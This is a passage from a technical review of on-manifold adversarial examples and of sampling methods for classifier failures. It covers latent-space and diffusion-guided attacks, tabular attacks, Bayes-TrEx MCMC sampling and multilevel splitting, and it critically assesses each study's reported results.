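In practice, Liu and colleagues usually approximate the solution to this problem by using resizing, fewer brightness levels, frequency filters or a learned denoiser. They list a latent diffusion model as a stronger option that takes more computation. The simple filters remove fine noise but contain no information about what a dog or a face looks like. They may still be enough for the paper's purpose of fooling networks the attacker cannot inspect. Liu and colleagues argue that different networks' decision boundaries agree better near the data than far from it. In tests on 12 networks, their method improved the transfer of 10 existing attacks. The method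 also learns a better starting point for the search, so not all of the gain comes from the projection.

### Searching over latent codes

The most common approach is to write the image as $x = g(z)$, where $g$ is a generative model, and to search over the latent code $z$. By the chain rule, the gradient for the code is

$$\nabla_z L = J_g^\top \, \nabla_x L$$

where $J_g$ is the table of rates at which each pixel changes with each number in the code. Multiplying by this table removes any part of the pixel gradient that the generator cannot produce.

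In the 101-coordinate example, an ideal generator for class A maps a standard normal code $z$ to the input $x = x_0 + \Sigma^{1/2} z$, where $x_0$ is the class mean. The gradient of the logit with respect to $z$ is $\Sigma^{1/2} w$. The generator multiplies a step in that direction by $\Sigma^{1/2}$ again, so the input moves along $\Sigma w$. Plain gradient descent on the code therefore finds the density-weighted attack without needing a value for $\lambda$. The code moves by a distance of 2, which lowers the log-density by half the square of that distance, or 2 nats.

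A real generator is neither linear nor ideal, so distance in latent space only roughly indicates how improbable an input is. Each step also takes more computation, because the search must run the generator as well as the classifier.

### Random search around an encoded image

Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, searched latent space without gradients. They trained a GAN on unlabelled data and then an inverter $I$, a network that estimates the code of a given image. Their target is the nearest code that changes the label:

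$$z^* = \arg\min_z \|z - I(x)\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(g(z)) \neq f(x)$$

The basic algorithm looks for it in expanding rings:

1. Compute the code $z' = I(x)$ and set the radius $r$ to 0.
2. Draw $N$ random changes with lengths between $r$ and $r + \Delta r$, and add each one to $z'$.
3. Generate an image from each new code and ask the classifier for its label.
4. If every label is still $f(x)$, increase $r$ by $\Delta r$ and go back to step 2. Otherwise, return the image whose code is closest to $z'$.

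The image experiments used $N = 5{,}000$ and $\Delta r = 0.01$. With 64-number codes for MNIST, adversarial examples against LeNet, a small convolutional network, lay at an average distance of 1.61. Reaching that distance takes about 161 rings, or roughly 800,000 generated images per adversarial example. A second version of the search starts with a wide range, repeatedly narrows it around the closest success so far, and then checks thin rings further in. It gave similar results about four times faster.

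However, the method needs only the model's outputs, so Zhao and colleagues could use it to attack a random forest, which has no gradients, and even Google Translate. The search continues until a label changes, so we learn little from its success rate and more from the distance. The average distance was 1.24 for a random forest with 90.45% accuracy and 1.61 for LeNet, which had 98.71% accuracy.

These distances are probably loose upper bounds. If the decision boundary were flat near $z'$, even the best of many thousands of random directions in 64 dimensions would be about 60 degrees off the shortest path to it, so the search would go about twice as far as necessary. In *Metrics and Methods for Robustness Evaluation of Neural Networks with Generative Models*, Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis (2020) used a latent version of PGD instead and found perceptually smaller changes than Zhao and colleagues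 did.

The search keeps the code close to the original image's code but lets the pixels change freely, and it has no mechanism for preserving the true label. Zhao and colleagues assume that a small enough change to the code won't change the class, and they acknowledge that this sometimes fails. When they attacked a classifier that separates churches from towers, the search sharpened roofs, narrowed buildings and turned a tree into a tower, and "tower" may be the correct label for an image that has gained one.

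### A gradient attack with one generator per class

Stutz and colleagues replaced the random search with gradients and added a safeguard for the label. Their attack encodes the image as $z = \mathrm{enc}(x)$ and looks for a change $\zeta$ to the code:

$$\max_{\zeta} \; L\big(f(\mathrm{dec}(z + \zeta)),\, y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\zeta\|_\infty \le \eta$$

Here $\mathrm{dec}$ is the decoder, which turns codes into images, and $y$ is the correct label. This is PGD applied to the code instead of the pixels. The researchers set $\eta$ to 0.3 and ran up to 40 steps from each of five random starts, so the attack needs at most 200 gradient computations per image, while the random search generates hundreds of thousands of images. But the attack requires access to the classifier's gradients, and it succeeds less often than pixel attacks.

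The changes it makes look like variations in the objects themselves. On EMNIST it removed the tail of a handwritten 8, and on Fashion-MNIST it removed the collar of a pullover.

Stutz and colleagues count an image $\tilde{x}$ as an on-manifold adversarial example only if the classifier gets it wrong while $y$ is still the most probable label under the true data distribution:

$$f(\tilde{x}) \neq y \quad \text{but} \quad p(y \mid \tilde{x}) > p(y' \mid \tilde{x}) \;\text{ for every other class } y'$$

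Nobody can compute these true probabilities for handwriting, so the researchers trained a separate generative model for each class, each combining a variational autoencoder with a GAN. A decoder trained only on 5s should draw a 5 whatever code it is given, so an attack that uses it should not be able to turn the 5 into a 6.

This safeguard depends on how well separated the classes are. Some people write a 7 that most readers would take for a 9, and a decoder trained on 7s may learn to draw that shape. An attacker searching for 7s that a classifier labels as 9 would tend to find the codes that produce it. The decoder can also draw badly, and one of the published examples is a misshapen "A".

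### Generating an adversarial example from scratch

An attacker who has a generator does not need an original image. Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, used a GAN that takes a class label as well as a code. To make an image of class $y_s$ that the classifier labels $y_t$, they minimised

$$-\log f(g(z, y_s))_{y_t} \;+\; \frac{\lambda_1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \max\big(|z_i - z_i^0| - \epsilon,\, 0\big) \;-\; \lambda_2 \log c(g(z, y_s))_{y_s}$$

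The first term rewards misclassification. The sum keeps the $m$ numbers of the code near a randomly drawn code $z^0$. Without it, every search for a given class might end at the same image. The last term uses $c$, an auxiliary classifier that comes with the GAN, to keep the image recognisable as class $y_s$.

Song and colleagues attacked adversarially trained networks. They counted an image as a success only if the network misclassified it and most of the five people who labelled it chose the intended class.

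| Adversarially trained network | Success rate of PGD | Success rate from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 10.4% | 85.2% |
| SVHN, photographs of house numbers | 59.9% | 84.2% |
| CelebA, male or female faces | 20.5% | 91.1% |

The two columns are not directly comparable. PGD had to stay within a norm bound but could aim for any wrong label, whereas the search from scratch had no norm bound but had to produce a specified label. The attack on a certified defence is not directly comparable with the defence's guarantee either. This network is mathematically guaranteed to have adversarial examples within an $L_\infty$ distance of 0.1 for at most 5.8% of MNIST images. Images made from scratch fooled it, and people agreed with the intended digit for 88.8% of them. The guarantee still holds because it covers only small changes to existing images.

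All the images in the certified test fooled the network by design, so the other 11.2% failed because people did not see the intended digit. For images meant to show a 1, people agreed only 57.3% of the time. *AT-GAN* (2019) points out more generally that an image can be unrealistic even when the auxiliary classifier labels it correctly. That classifier is also a neural network, so the search can fool it too.

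An ordinary ResNet correctly classified 92.7% of the images that fooled the adversarially trained MNIST network, so most of them were not difficult digits. The search had found weaknesses specific to that network.

Song and colleagues also tried adding a small, trainable pattern of noise to the generator's output. When the noise could change each MNIST pixel by up to 0.3, the ResNet's accuracy on the resulting images fell to 73.8%. However, the noise can move images outside the generator's range, and therefore off the estimated data manifold.

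### Improbable latent codes

A search restricted to a generator's outputs can still return an atypical one. Goodfellow and colleagues described how many small changes to pixels add up. Song and colleagues explain their attack the same way, except that the small changes are to the numbers in the generator's input code. A random code would hardly ever contain so many small shifts in the attacker's favour.

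Standard normal codes with 64 numbers have a typical length of about $\sqrt{64} = 8$, and only about one in 20 million is longer than 12. A gradient search with no limit on $z$ can easily reach that length. The generator will have been trained on few or no codes that long, so there is little reason to expect a realistic image.

Checking the length of a code is not enough to tell whether it is realistic. Suppose a code of length 8 is perpendicular to the direction that helps the attacker most. The attacker moves it 6 units in that direction, making its length 10, then shrinks it back to 8. Its length is ordinary, but its component in that direction is 4.8, and fewer than one random code in a million has a component that large.

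Stutz and colleagues limit each of the ten numbers in their learned codes to between −2 and 2. This box excludes about 37% of standard normal codes but still allows some very unlikely ones, since only about one random code in 59,000 is as far from the origin as the box's corners. The limit on $\zeta$ does more to keep their results ordinary, because it keeps the search near its starting point, the code of a real image.

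Buzhinsky and colleagues limit the search by the likelihood of the change to the code, and they use a kind of noise that preserves the distribution of codes. Simply adding noise to a code tends to make it too long. One can avoid this by shrinking the code at the same time, as in

$$z_{\text{new}} = \sqrt{1 - a^2}\; z + a\, n$$

If $z$ and $n$ are independent standard normal codes, $z_{\text{new}}$ is also standard normal for any $a$ between 0 and 1. But an attacker chooses $n$ to do the most damage instead of drawing it at random. Bounding the likelihood of $n$ limits how unusual it can be, but the search still returns the worst input it can find within that bound. Measuring how often a classifier fails on realistic inputs requires random sampling.

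### Guiding a diffusion model

Because a diffusion model builds each image over many steps, an attack can intervene along the way. At step $t$ the noisy image is $x_t = \alpha_t x_0 + \beta_t n$, where $x_0$ is the clean image and $n$ is noise. A trained network $\epsilon(x_t, t)$ estimates the noise, and subtracting it gives an estimate of the finished image:

$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \beta_t \, \epsilon(x_t, t)}{\alpha_t}$$

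The same network supplies the score, $\nabla \log p(x_t) = -\epsilon(x_t, t)/\beta_t$, which points towards more probable noisy images. To create an image of class $y$ that a classifier labels $\tilde{y}$, the attacker adds the classifier's gradient to the score:

$$\nabla_{x_t} \log p(x_t \mid y) + s \, \nabla_{x_t} \log f(\hat{x}_0)_{\tilde{y}}$$

The diffusion model then removes some noise in this adjusted direction, and the cycle repeats. The number $s$ sets the strength of the attack. The classifier receives $\hat{x}_0$ because ordinary classifiers are not trained on noisy images. *ScoreAdv* (2025) also alternates between the two models, following each denoising step with a perturbation based on the classifier's gradient.

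Combining a diffusion model with a classifier's gradient can still produce ordinary adversarial examples. *NatADiff* (Collins, French and colleagues, 2025) compares images made with and without the classifier's gradient and finds that they differ by no more than a standard norm-bounded perturbation. It suggests that the diffusion model pulls the image towards natural ones while the classifier pulls it towards the nearest input with the wrong label. Such inputs lie extremely close to natural images, so the process settles on a natural image plus an almost invisible change.

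To prevent this, they average the classifier's logits over transformed copies of the image, since small adversarial changes rarely survive rotation or cropping. This was not enough by itself, because with the nearby solutions gone, the gradient tended to push the image off the manifold toward more distant ones. They therefore also steer the diffusion model with a prompt that names both classes, such as "banana and burger". At some steps they add noise back and denoise again so the model can repair the image.

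The table shows results for attacks that used the gradients of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The average covers nine networks, including the ResNet-50. FID is the Fréchet Inception Distance, where lower is better.

| Attack | Fooled the ResNet-50 | Average over nine networks | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.4% | 17.6% | not given |
| Plain classifier guidance, similar target class | 99.9% | 45.7% | 50.2 |
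| Collins and colleagues, similar target class | 99.3% | 68.2% | 51.4 |
| Collins and colleagues, random target class | 96.9% | 56.8% | 66.5 |

Each image took about 103 seconds on a powerful graphics card. When an attempt fails, the algorithm strengthens the guidance and tries again, so part of the high success rate comes from these retries.

The success rates may also be too high. They count any label other than the requested class as an error, but a prompt that names a banana and a burger may produce a picture in which the banana really is the main object. With random target classes, the attack fooled a large vision transformer 98.5% of the time, but image quality worsened (the FID rose to 88.0), and Collins and colleagues attribute some of that success to visible artifacts.

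These attacks build a picture from noise, so no original image limits what may change. In *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) start from a photograph instead and use only the classifier's output probabilities. They run the last 5 of 20 denoising steps in reverse to find a noisy version from which the diffusion model can regenerate the photograph. They then alternate denoising with small edits, choosing each edit by testing changes on the classifier. Each edit can alter a latent value by at most 0.1.

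The average accuracy of eleven networks fell from 89.4% to 21.3% with at most 360 queries per image, and to 12.1% with at most 720. The FID was about 59.5 in both cases, close to the 57.8 of the original photographs. Steering the diffusion model towards the classifier's second choice cut accuracy further, to 6.1%, but raised the FID to 67.4.

Most of this attack's power comes from the edits, with little from the diffusion model's guidance. A ResNet-50 kept an accuracy of 85.2% with guidance alone but dropped to 20.8% with edits alone. The last edit comes after the final denoising step, so only the decoder that converts the latent into pixels can smooth it out. The latent is a compressed picture with thousands of values, far more than the ten-number codes of Stutz and colleagues, so it has room for changes that resemble noise. A good FID does not rule out such changes, because FID compares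 whole collections of images and can miss a faint pattern in each one.

### Records in a database

The constraint is easier to see in tabular data, where each input is a row of named features. If an attack changes the education level of a 17-year-old in a lending database to a doctorate, every value is ordinary but the combination almost never occurs. Changing the same person's work experience to 20 years would make the record impossible.

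Norm bounds work badly for data that mixes categories and numbers. Software usually stores a category as a list of 0s with a single 1, such as [0, 1, 0]. Switching to another category always has an $L_2$ size of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, while a number scaled to lie between 0 and 1 can move by at most 1. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (He, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) points out that a strict bound therefore rules out nearly all changes of category, and a loose one allows very large changes to the numbers. The fast gradient sign method can also produce lists such as [0.1, 0.9, 0.1], which do not correspond to any category.

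He and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder that handles both kinds of feature and then ran a version of Carlini and Wagner's attack on its codes. For a record with code $z$ and correct label $y$, they minimise

$$\lambda \max\Big(Z(\tilde{x})_y - \max_{i \neq y} Z(\tilde{x})_i + \kappa,\; 0\Big) + \|\delta\|_2^2, \qquad \tilde{x} = \mathrm{dec}(z + \delta)$$

The decoder picks the most probable category for each categorical feature, so the result always has valid entries. The code stays close to the original, but any column may change, including ones an applicant could not alter, such as age.

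An attack must be realistic to count as successful here, so the researchers measure the share of attacks that fool the classifier and remain statistically indistinguishable from the original data. Across six datasets and three types of classifier, their attack produced far fewer outliers than the fast gradient sign method or PGD. The attack works well only when the autoencoder reconstructs records accurately, which requires enough training data.

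An autoencoder learns which combinations are common, but it does not guarantee that a record obeys any particular rule. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a review of 53 studies, notes that generative models often have difficulty capturing complex dependencies between features. *CaFA* (2025) enforces the rules directly. After attacking a record, it uses a SAT solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of logical conditions, to project the result onto a record that meets the database's constraints while trying to keep the wrong label. This would rule out the 17-year-old with 20 years of experience, but it would allow the 17-year-old with a doctorate unless the constraints forbade that combination.

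Earlier attacks that respected such constraints often failed, and their designers concluded that the constraints themselves make classifiers more robust. But a poor search can also produce a low success rate. The constraints leave fewer acceptable records and make them harder for a gradient method to reach, so a better search might still find some that the classifier gets wrong.

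## How does sampling realistic inputs differ from optimising them?

An optimiser searches for an input that produces a given output and returns the best-scoring one or the first it reaches. Studying how a classifier behaves on real data requires a representative sample of all the real inputs that produce that output. A generative model can help with either task, but the resulting inputs differ even when both kinds look realistic.

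The input with the highest density of any that meets the target can still lie far outside the typical set, as it does for the 101-coordinate classifier. The most probable change that took a central member of class A to the boundary left all 100 minor coordinates within 0.004 standard deviations of zero. The chance that a real member of the class has all of them that close to zero is about $10^{-250}$. Real members on the boundary also have an $s$ near 0, but their minor coordinates vary by the usual 0.01.

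### Rejection sampling

Rejection sampling is the simplest way to draw fair samples of inputs that produce a target output. It generates inputs at random from a generative model, runs the classifier on each, and discards those whose output is too far from the target. Apart from this tolerance, the method is exact for the generative model in use. The inputs it keeps are independent and have the same relative proportions as in the model's distribution. The fraction kept also estimates how often the model generates inputs with outputs that close to the target.

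Sampling becomes impractical when the target output is rare. An output with probability $q$ takes $1/q$ draws on average, so a one-in-a-billion output takes a billion. In the 101-coordinate example, about one member of class A in 930 has a logit within 0.01 of zero. That is manageable, but the target there is a single number. A ten-class classifier has nine outputs that can vary freely, and making the tolerance ten times tighter for all of them multiplies the number of draws by about $10^9$. *Asymptotically exact inference in differentiable generative models* (Graham and Storkey, 2016) describes the same difficulty in fitting simulators to observations, where the share of accepted draws goes to zero as the tolerance does.

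### Widening the level set

By Bayes' rule, the distribution of real inputs with the output $p^*$ is

$$p(x \mid f(x) = p^*) \;\propto\; p(x)\; p(f(x) = p^* \mid x)$$

A classifier always gives the same output for the same input, so the last factor is zero everywhere except on the level set. This leaves the data distribution restricted to the level set.

The restriction needs some care, because a level set has no volume. Suppose a sampler accepts every input whose output is within a tiny tolerance of $p^*$. The accepted inputs form a thin shell around the level set, and the shell is thinner where the output changes more steeply. For inputs generated from codes, $x = g(z)$, Graham and Storkey show that the density along the level set is proportional to

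$$\frac{p(z)}{\sqrt{\det(J J^\top)}}$$

where $J$ is the table of rates at which the freely varying outputs change with the code. With one such output, the denominator is the length of its gradient. If a classifier switches from "1" to "7" over a tenth of the distance, it will have roughly a tenth as many ambiguous inputs.

Bayes-TrEx, the method of Booth and colleagues, replaces the exact condition with a soft one. It adds imaginary Gaussian noise of width $\sigma$ to each of the classifier's outputs and asks which inputs could have produced $p^*$ after the noise. The distribution becomes

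$$p(x)\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|f(x) - p^*\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

up to a constant. Taking the negative logarithm and multiplying by $2\sigma^2$ gives

$$\|f(x) - p^*\|^2 \;-\; 2\sigma^2 \log p(x)$$

which is the penalised objective $d(f(x), p^*) - \lambda \log p(x)$ with $\lambda = 2\sigma^2$. An optimiser would look for the one input that minimises this expression, whereas a sampler draws inputs in proportion to their probability under the distribution it came from.

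As $\sigma$ shrinks, the distribution approaches the exact one but becomes harder to explore. It is almost zero away from the level set, so random steps rarely land anywhere useful, and in the limit there is no gradient to follow. The classifier matters less as $\sigma$ grows, and the samples approach ordinary draws from $p(x)$. Booth and colleagues use $\sigma = 0.05$ in all their experiments. At that value, an input that misses the target by 0.05 for one class keeps 61% of its weight, and one that misses by 0.2 keeps 0.03%.

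In *Sampling Prediction-Matching Examples in Neural Networks*, a forerunner of Bayes-TrEx, Booth, Shah and colleagues (2020) softened the condition with a Dirichlet distribution instead of a Gaussian. A Dirichlet is a distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to one. They tested the method on drawings of houses and rockets, for which they had written the data distribution themselves. The classifier's average confidence was 51.0% when the target was an even split between the two classes, and 94.9% when the target was 99.9%.

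### Sampling with a Markov chain

Markov chain Monte Carlo, or MCMC, draws from a distribution like this by wandering through it. Bayes-TrEx moves through latent codes instead of pixels, as the searches in the previous section did. The basic version works as follows:

1. Start from a random code $z$.
2. Propose a nearby code $z'$, generate its image and classify it.
3. Divide the probability of $z'$ under the softened distribution by that of $z$.
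4. Move to $z'$ if the ratio is above 1. Otherwise, move with a probability equal to the ratio, or else stay at $z$ and count it again.

In the long run, the chain spends time in each region in proportion to the region's probability. The procedure uses only ratios of probabilities, so the unknown normalising constant cancels. It also doesn't need the classifier's gradient. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a variant that does use gradients, can make longer moves without having most of its proposals rejected.

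A drawback of sampling is that successive samples resemble one another, and a chain can spend its whole run in one cluster of solutions and miss the others. Nobody has a reliable general test for when to stop. Booth and colleagues chose their stopping points by trial and by computing time. They drew 2,000 samples for each MNIST or Fashion-MNIST target and 500 for most CLEVR targets, which works out at between half an hour and just over an hour per target on one graphics card.

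Graham and Storkey's version of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo avoids the softening by solving a small system of equations after each step to return to the exact level set. It requires a differentiable generator, and its guarantees assume a connected level set. Neither condition holds in general for Booth and colleagues' problems. Their CLEVR renderer has no gradients, and the images that are ambiguous to a network may well form separate clusters.

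### How closely the samples matched their targets

For CLEVR, a dataset of computer-rendered scenes containing cubes, spheres and cylinders, the researchers wrote the data distribution by hand as a distribution over lists of objects with positions and colours. They tested a classifier that CLEVR's creators had published. For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, they trained variational autoencoders and GANs with codes of only five numbers.

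The table gives the classifier's average output, and its standard deviation, for a selection of targets.

| Target | Dataset | Output on the samples |
|---|---|---|
| "4" at 1 | MNIST | 1.00 ± 0.01 |
| "Two blue spheres" at 1 | CLEVR | 0.89 ± 0.25 |
| "1" and "7" at 0.5 each | MNIST | 0.49 ± 0.02 and 0.49 ± 0.03 |
| "T-shirt" and "dress" at 0.5 each | Fashion-MNIST | 0.48 ± 0.02 and 0.48 ± 0.02 |
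| "8" at 0.6 and "9" at 0.4 | MNIST | 0.58 ± 0.04 and 0.37 ± 0.04 |
| "8" at 0.1 and "9" at 0.9 | MNIST | 0.03 ± 0.04 and 0.94 ± 0.05 |
| "Bag" at 1, with no bags in the data | Fashion-MNIST | 0.97 ± 0.03 |
| "Two cylinders" at 1, with no cylinders in the data | CLEVR | 0.55 ± 0.23 |

Most outputs are close to their targets. The row with targets of 0.1 and 0.9 is further off because of the softening. An ordinary 9, with outputs of 0 and 1, misses those targets by only two widths of $\sigma$ in each class, so it keeps about 2% of its weight. Ordinary 9s are so much more common than slightly ambiguous ones that they still make up much of the sample. With targets of 0.2 and 0.8, an ordinary 9 would keep only about a ten-millionth of its weight, and the average outputs were much closer, at 0.17 and 0.79.

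The miss on two cylinders is too large for the softening to explain. Either the chains ran too briefly to reach the right scenes, or such scenes are extremely rare. Sampling also failed to produce confident "trousers" errors on Fashion-MNIST.

### Ambiguous images and confident errors

Ten classes form 45 pairs. Booth and colleagues used the autoencoder to find ambiguous MNIST images for 38 pairs and ambiguous Fashion-MNIST images for 28. They then searched each dataset's 10,000 test images for any where the classifier assigned a probability between 40% and 60% to each of two classes. MNIST had 12 such images, covering 10 pairs, and Fashion-MNIST had 162, covering 12.

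The sampler's wider coverage helps show where the classifier's boundaries lie. In images between 8 and 9, for example, the lower loop gradually shrank to a stroke, while images between T-shirt and trousers had short sleeves on top and two legs below. The test set may still be representative, though. If none of its 10,000 images falls between a given pair of classes, the true rate of such images is probably below 3 in 10,000, and a sampler aimed at that pair can find examples however rare they are. The autoencoder's images were also blurry. Those to which the classifier assigned equal probability for all ten digits looked like several digits laid over one another, which few people would write.

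To find confident errors, the researchers removed a class from the data. A GAN trained on every digit except 1 should never draw a 1, so the classifier is wrong if it confidently labels one of the GAN's images a 1. With this method, they found that the classifier mistook thin 8s for 1s, some styles of 6 and 9 for 4s, and chunky shoes for bags. In one CLEVR scene with only cubes and cylinders, the classifier was 97.1% confident that there was exactly one sphere. A saliency map, which marks the pixels that most affect an output, highlighted a small red cylinder. After the researchers removed the cylinder, the confidence fell to 0.1%. On handwriting, the method has the same weakness as Stutz and colleagues' separate decoders, because some 9s look like 4s.

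The classifier made few genuine, confident errors on the MNIST test set. It disagreed with the label at a confidence of 85% or more on 84 images. Booth and colleagues relabelled all 84 by hand and judged the dataset's label wrong in 60, leaving 24 real mistakes. For Fashion-MNIST they checked 93 of 802 confident disagreements, and they reported 42 wrong labels in the main text but 52 in the appendix. Wrong labels are common in general. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimates, from human checks, that they make up at least 3.3% of ten widely used test sets on average. But that average can't confirm the figure for any one dataset, and the 60 MNIST cases rest on the researchers' own reading of the digits.

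### A more accurate model that was worse where confident

Another experiment compared two classifiers trained to read digits from SVHN's photographs of house numbers. The baseline was trained only on those photographs. The other used adversarial discriminative domain adaptation (ADDA), which also trains on MNIST images without their labels. ADDA raised accuracy on MNIST from 61% to 71%.

Booth and colleagues then used a GAN trained on MNIST to sample digits that each classifier was almost certain about, and labelled ten per class by hand. The baseline classified 80% of these images correctly, and the adapted model 72%. In one group of samples, every image that the adapted model confidently called a 1 was a 0. The researchers concluded that adaptation had made the model overconfident.

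The evidence for this is weak. With 100 images per model, a gap of eight percentage points is only about 1.3 standard errors, and the real uncertainty is larger because samples from the same chain are not fully independent. The samples also give every predicted class equal weight, however often the model predicts it. Since MNIST has labels, a simpler check would have been to compare the models' accuracies on the real test images that each classifies with, for example, at least 95% confidence. The sampler would be more useful for showing what the errors look like, such as the 0s that the model classified as 1s.

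### When the sampler finds nothing

Booth and colleagues rarely found ambiguous images with the GAN, which generates much sharper digits than the autoencoder. In the earlier study, a GAN had yielded fewer than ten distinct samples per target. Either the GAN's latent space is hard for a Markov chain to explore, or the classifier is rarely uncertain about sharp images.

To separate these possibilities, the researchers trained a new classifier to split its probability evenly between each digit's correct class and the next one up. With the same GAN, the sampler now found ambiguous images for all ten neighbouring pairs, so they attributed the earlier failures to the original classifier's overconfidence.

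But the new task was much easier. The modified classifier is undecided between 0 and 1 on practically every 0, and 0s make up about a tenth of all the images. An ordinary classifier's ambiguous images may occupy a region so small that a chain can easily miss it, and the thickness formula predicts a particularly thin region for a classifier whose output changes abruptly. The experiment shows that the GAN does not prevent sampling altogether, but it can't show that the sampler would have found a small region if one existed. The crude method would help here. If a million random images from the GAN included no ambiguous ones, their rate would very probably be below 3 in a million.

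The dimension of the codes is also a limit. Five numbers can encode a rough MNIST digit, but a photograph needs more, and Booth and colleagues describe MCMC in high-dimensional latent spaces as an open problem.

### Between a search and a sampler

Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, had already generated photograph-sized images with a rule that covers both optimisation and sampling. Three of them had made the unrecognisable "fooling" images of 2014. The rule for an image of class $c$ is

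$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon_1 \nabla \log p(x_t) + \epsilon_2 \nabla \log f(x_t)_c + \epsilon_3 n_t$$

where $n_t$ is fresh standard normal noise. The first gradient makes the image more like a real picture of anything, the second makes the classifier more confident, and the noise keeps the process moving.

Setting $(\epsilon_1, \epsilon_2, \epsilon_3)$ to $(0, 1, 0)$ gives the unconstrained attack. Nguyen and colleagues point out that this amounts to assuming a uniform $p(x)$, under which static is as likely as a photograph. Setting $\epsilon_1$ above zero without adding noise gives a penalised search. If $\epsilon_1 = \epsilon_2 = \epsilon_3^2/2$ and the steps are small, the rule becomes a Langevin sampler, which draws inputs with probability density proportional to $p(x)\,f(x)_c$.

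The researchers needed only the gradient of $\log p(x)$, not $p(x)$ itself. They estimated it with a denoising autoencoder, which supplies the gradient the same way a diffusion model does, by removing noise from its input. Sampling in pixel space gave poor results and the chain moved slowly, so they sampled the codes of an image generator instead.

Their previous method searched those codes with only a simple Gaussian penalty, and different starting points tended to produce the same picture. For "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, it repeatedly produced a close-up of one plant against a green background. Adding a learned model of which codes are realistic gave much more varied cardoons. The new method could also target a single unit inside a classifier. It showed that a unit earlier researchers had called a face detector also responded to dogs' faces and to the windows of a house, which a single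 optimised image could easily have failed to show.

However, the best pictures used multipliers of $10^{-5}$ for the realism term, 1 for the classifier's gradient and $10^{-17}$ for the noise. The gradient's multiplier was therefore 100,000 times larger than the realism term's, and the noise was practically zero, which makes the method much closer to a search than to a fair sampler. The images show that many kinds of cardoon score highly with the classifier, but not how common each kind is. When a captioning network replaced the classifier, some results were again unrecognisable images with high scores.

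### An attack as a product of two densities

Zhang, Zhang and Wischik (2023), in *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective*, describe ordinary attacks in the same terms. To turn an image $x_0$ into one that the classifier labels $t$, they draw from

$$p_{\text{adv}}(x) \;\propto\; \exp\big(-c\,L(x, t)\big)\; p_{\text{dis}}(x \mid x_0)$$

The first factor is high where the classifier favours $t$, and the second is high for images that resemble $x_0$. They prove that running a Langevin sampler on the objective of Szegedy and colleagues draws from a product of this form. They propose using a generative model as $p_{\text{dis}}$ instead of the Gaussian that a squared $L_2$ penalty implies.

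The second factor largely determines whether sampling finds errors. When $L$ is the cross-entropy and $c = 1$, the first factor is $f(x)_t$. If the classifier is accurate, multiplying this by the whole data distribution $p(x)$ and sampling from the result gives ordinary pictures of class $t$. Nguyen and colleagues wanted such pictures, but these pictures don't help find errors. An attacker has to restrict the second factor to images that are not $t$, either by centring it on $x_0$ or by leaving out a class, as Booth and colleagues did.

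For each MNIST image, Zhang and colleagues trained a model on shifted, rotated and warped copies of it. They attacked an adversarially trained network and tuned every attack method so that people still recognised the original digit about 90% of the time.

| Share of 1,800 attempts | PGD | Gaussian density | Learned density |
|---|---|---|---|
| People saw the original digit | 88.4% | 89.3% | 92.6% |
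| Fooled the attacked network | 25.3% | 30.2% | 100% |
| Fooled an ordinarily trained version | 15.1% | 17.4% | 61.4% |
| Fooled a certified defence | 10.7% | 12.3% | 39.2% |

The success rate is 100% because rejection sampling discarded the failures. The transfer results are more informative, although part of the advantage probably comes from being able to rotate and warp a digit, which the network's training against small pixel changes did not cover.

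On ImageNet they fine-tuned a diffusion model on each photograph and varied $c$. A larger $c$, like a smaller $\sigma$, gives the classifier more influence relative to the data. Raising $c$ from 5 to 20 increased the average success rate against eight other networks from 51.6% to 59.6%, but it also made the changes easier to spot. When people were asked which of two pictures a computer had altered, they chose wrongly 31.2% of the time at $c = 5$ and 25.4% at $c = 20$, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

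In *Concept-Based Adversarial Attack*, Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues (2025) replaced the single image with a concept, such as one particular corgi in any pose or setting. They fine-tuned a diffusion model on a few photographs and 30 generated pictures of each of 26 animals and objects, then attacked a ResNet-50 with 30 target classes. Keeping the best of ten samples each time, they reached the target class in 97.8% of cases, compared with 59.2% for the version based on one image. They attribute this to the broader density overlapping more with the region where the classifier favours the target. If the overlap is small, nearly every sample either fails to fool the classifier or no longer looks like the original.

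However, the attack transferred poorly to other networks. Its success rate on them was at most 11.5%, even when the target only had to be among a network's top five guesses. Keeping the best of ten samples also makes the method a search rather than plain sampling, so the results are weak evidence of how often a ResNet-50 would misclassify an ordinary photograph of the corgi.

### Estimating how often a behaviour occurs

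Fair samples show which kinds of input lead to an output and in what proportions, but they do not give the output's overall probability, because it cancels in the ratios the Markov chain uses. Rejection sampling estimates that probability directly but fails when the output is very rare.

Multilevel splitting gets around this by breaking a rare event into a series of more common ones. Choose a score $s(x)$ that exceeds a threshold $\tau$ exactly when the behaviour occurs, and a rising series of levels $L_1 < \dots < L_K = \tau$, with $L_0$ below every possible score. Then

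$$\Pr(s \geq \tau) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \Pr(s \geq L_k \mid s \geq L_{k-1})$$

The sampler starts with random inputs, discards those below the first level, copies the rest, and uses MCMC to move the copies apart while keeping them above that level. It then repeats this for the next level. If each level keeps a tenth of the inputs, nine levels reach a probability of $10^{-9}$. With 1,000 inputs per level and perfect mixing, the estimate would have a relative error of about 28%. Plain sampling would need about 12 billion draws to match that error.

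*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and Teh, 2018) used this method to estimate the share of inputs for which a network violates a given property. Formal verification only shows whether any violation exists, so it gives the same result for a network that fails on one input in a billion as for one that fails on one in ten.

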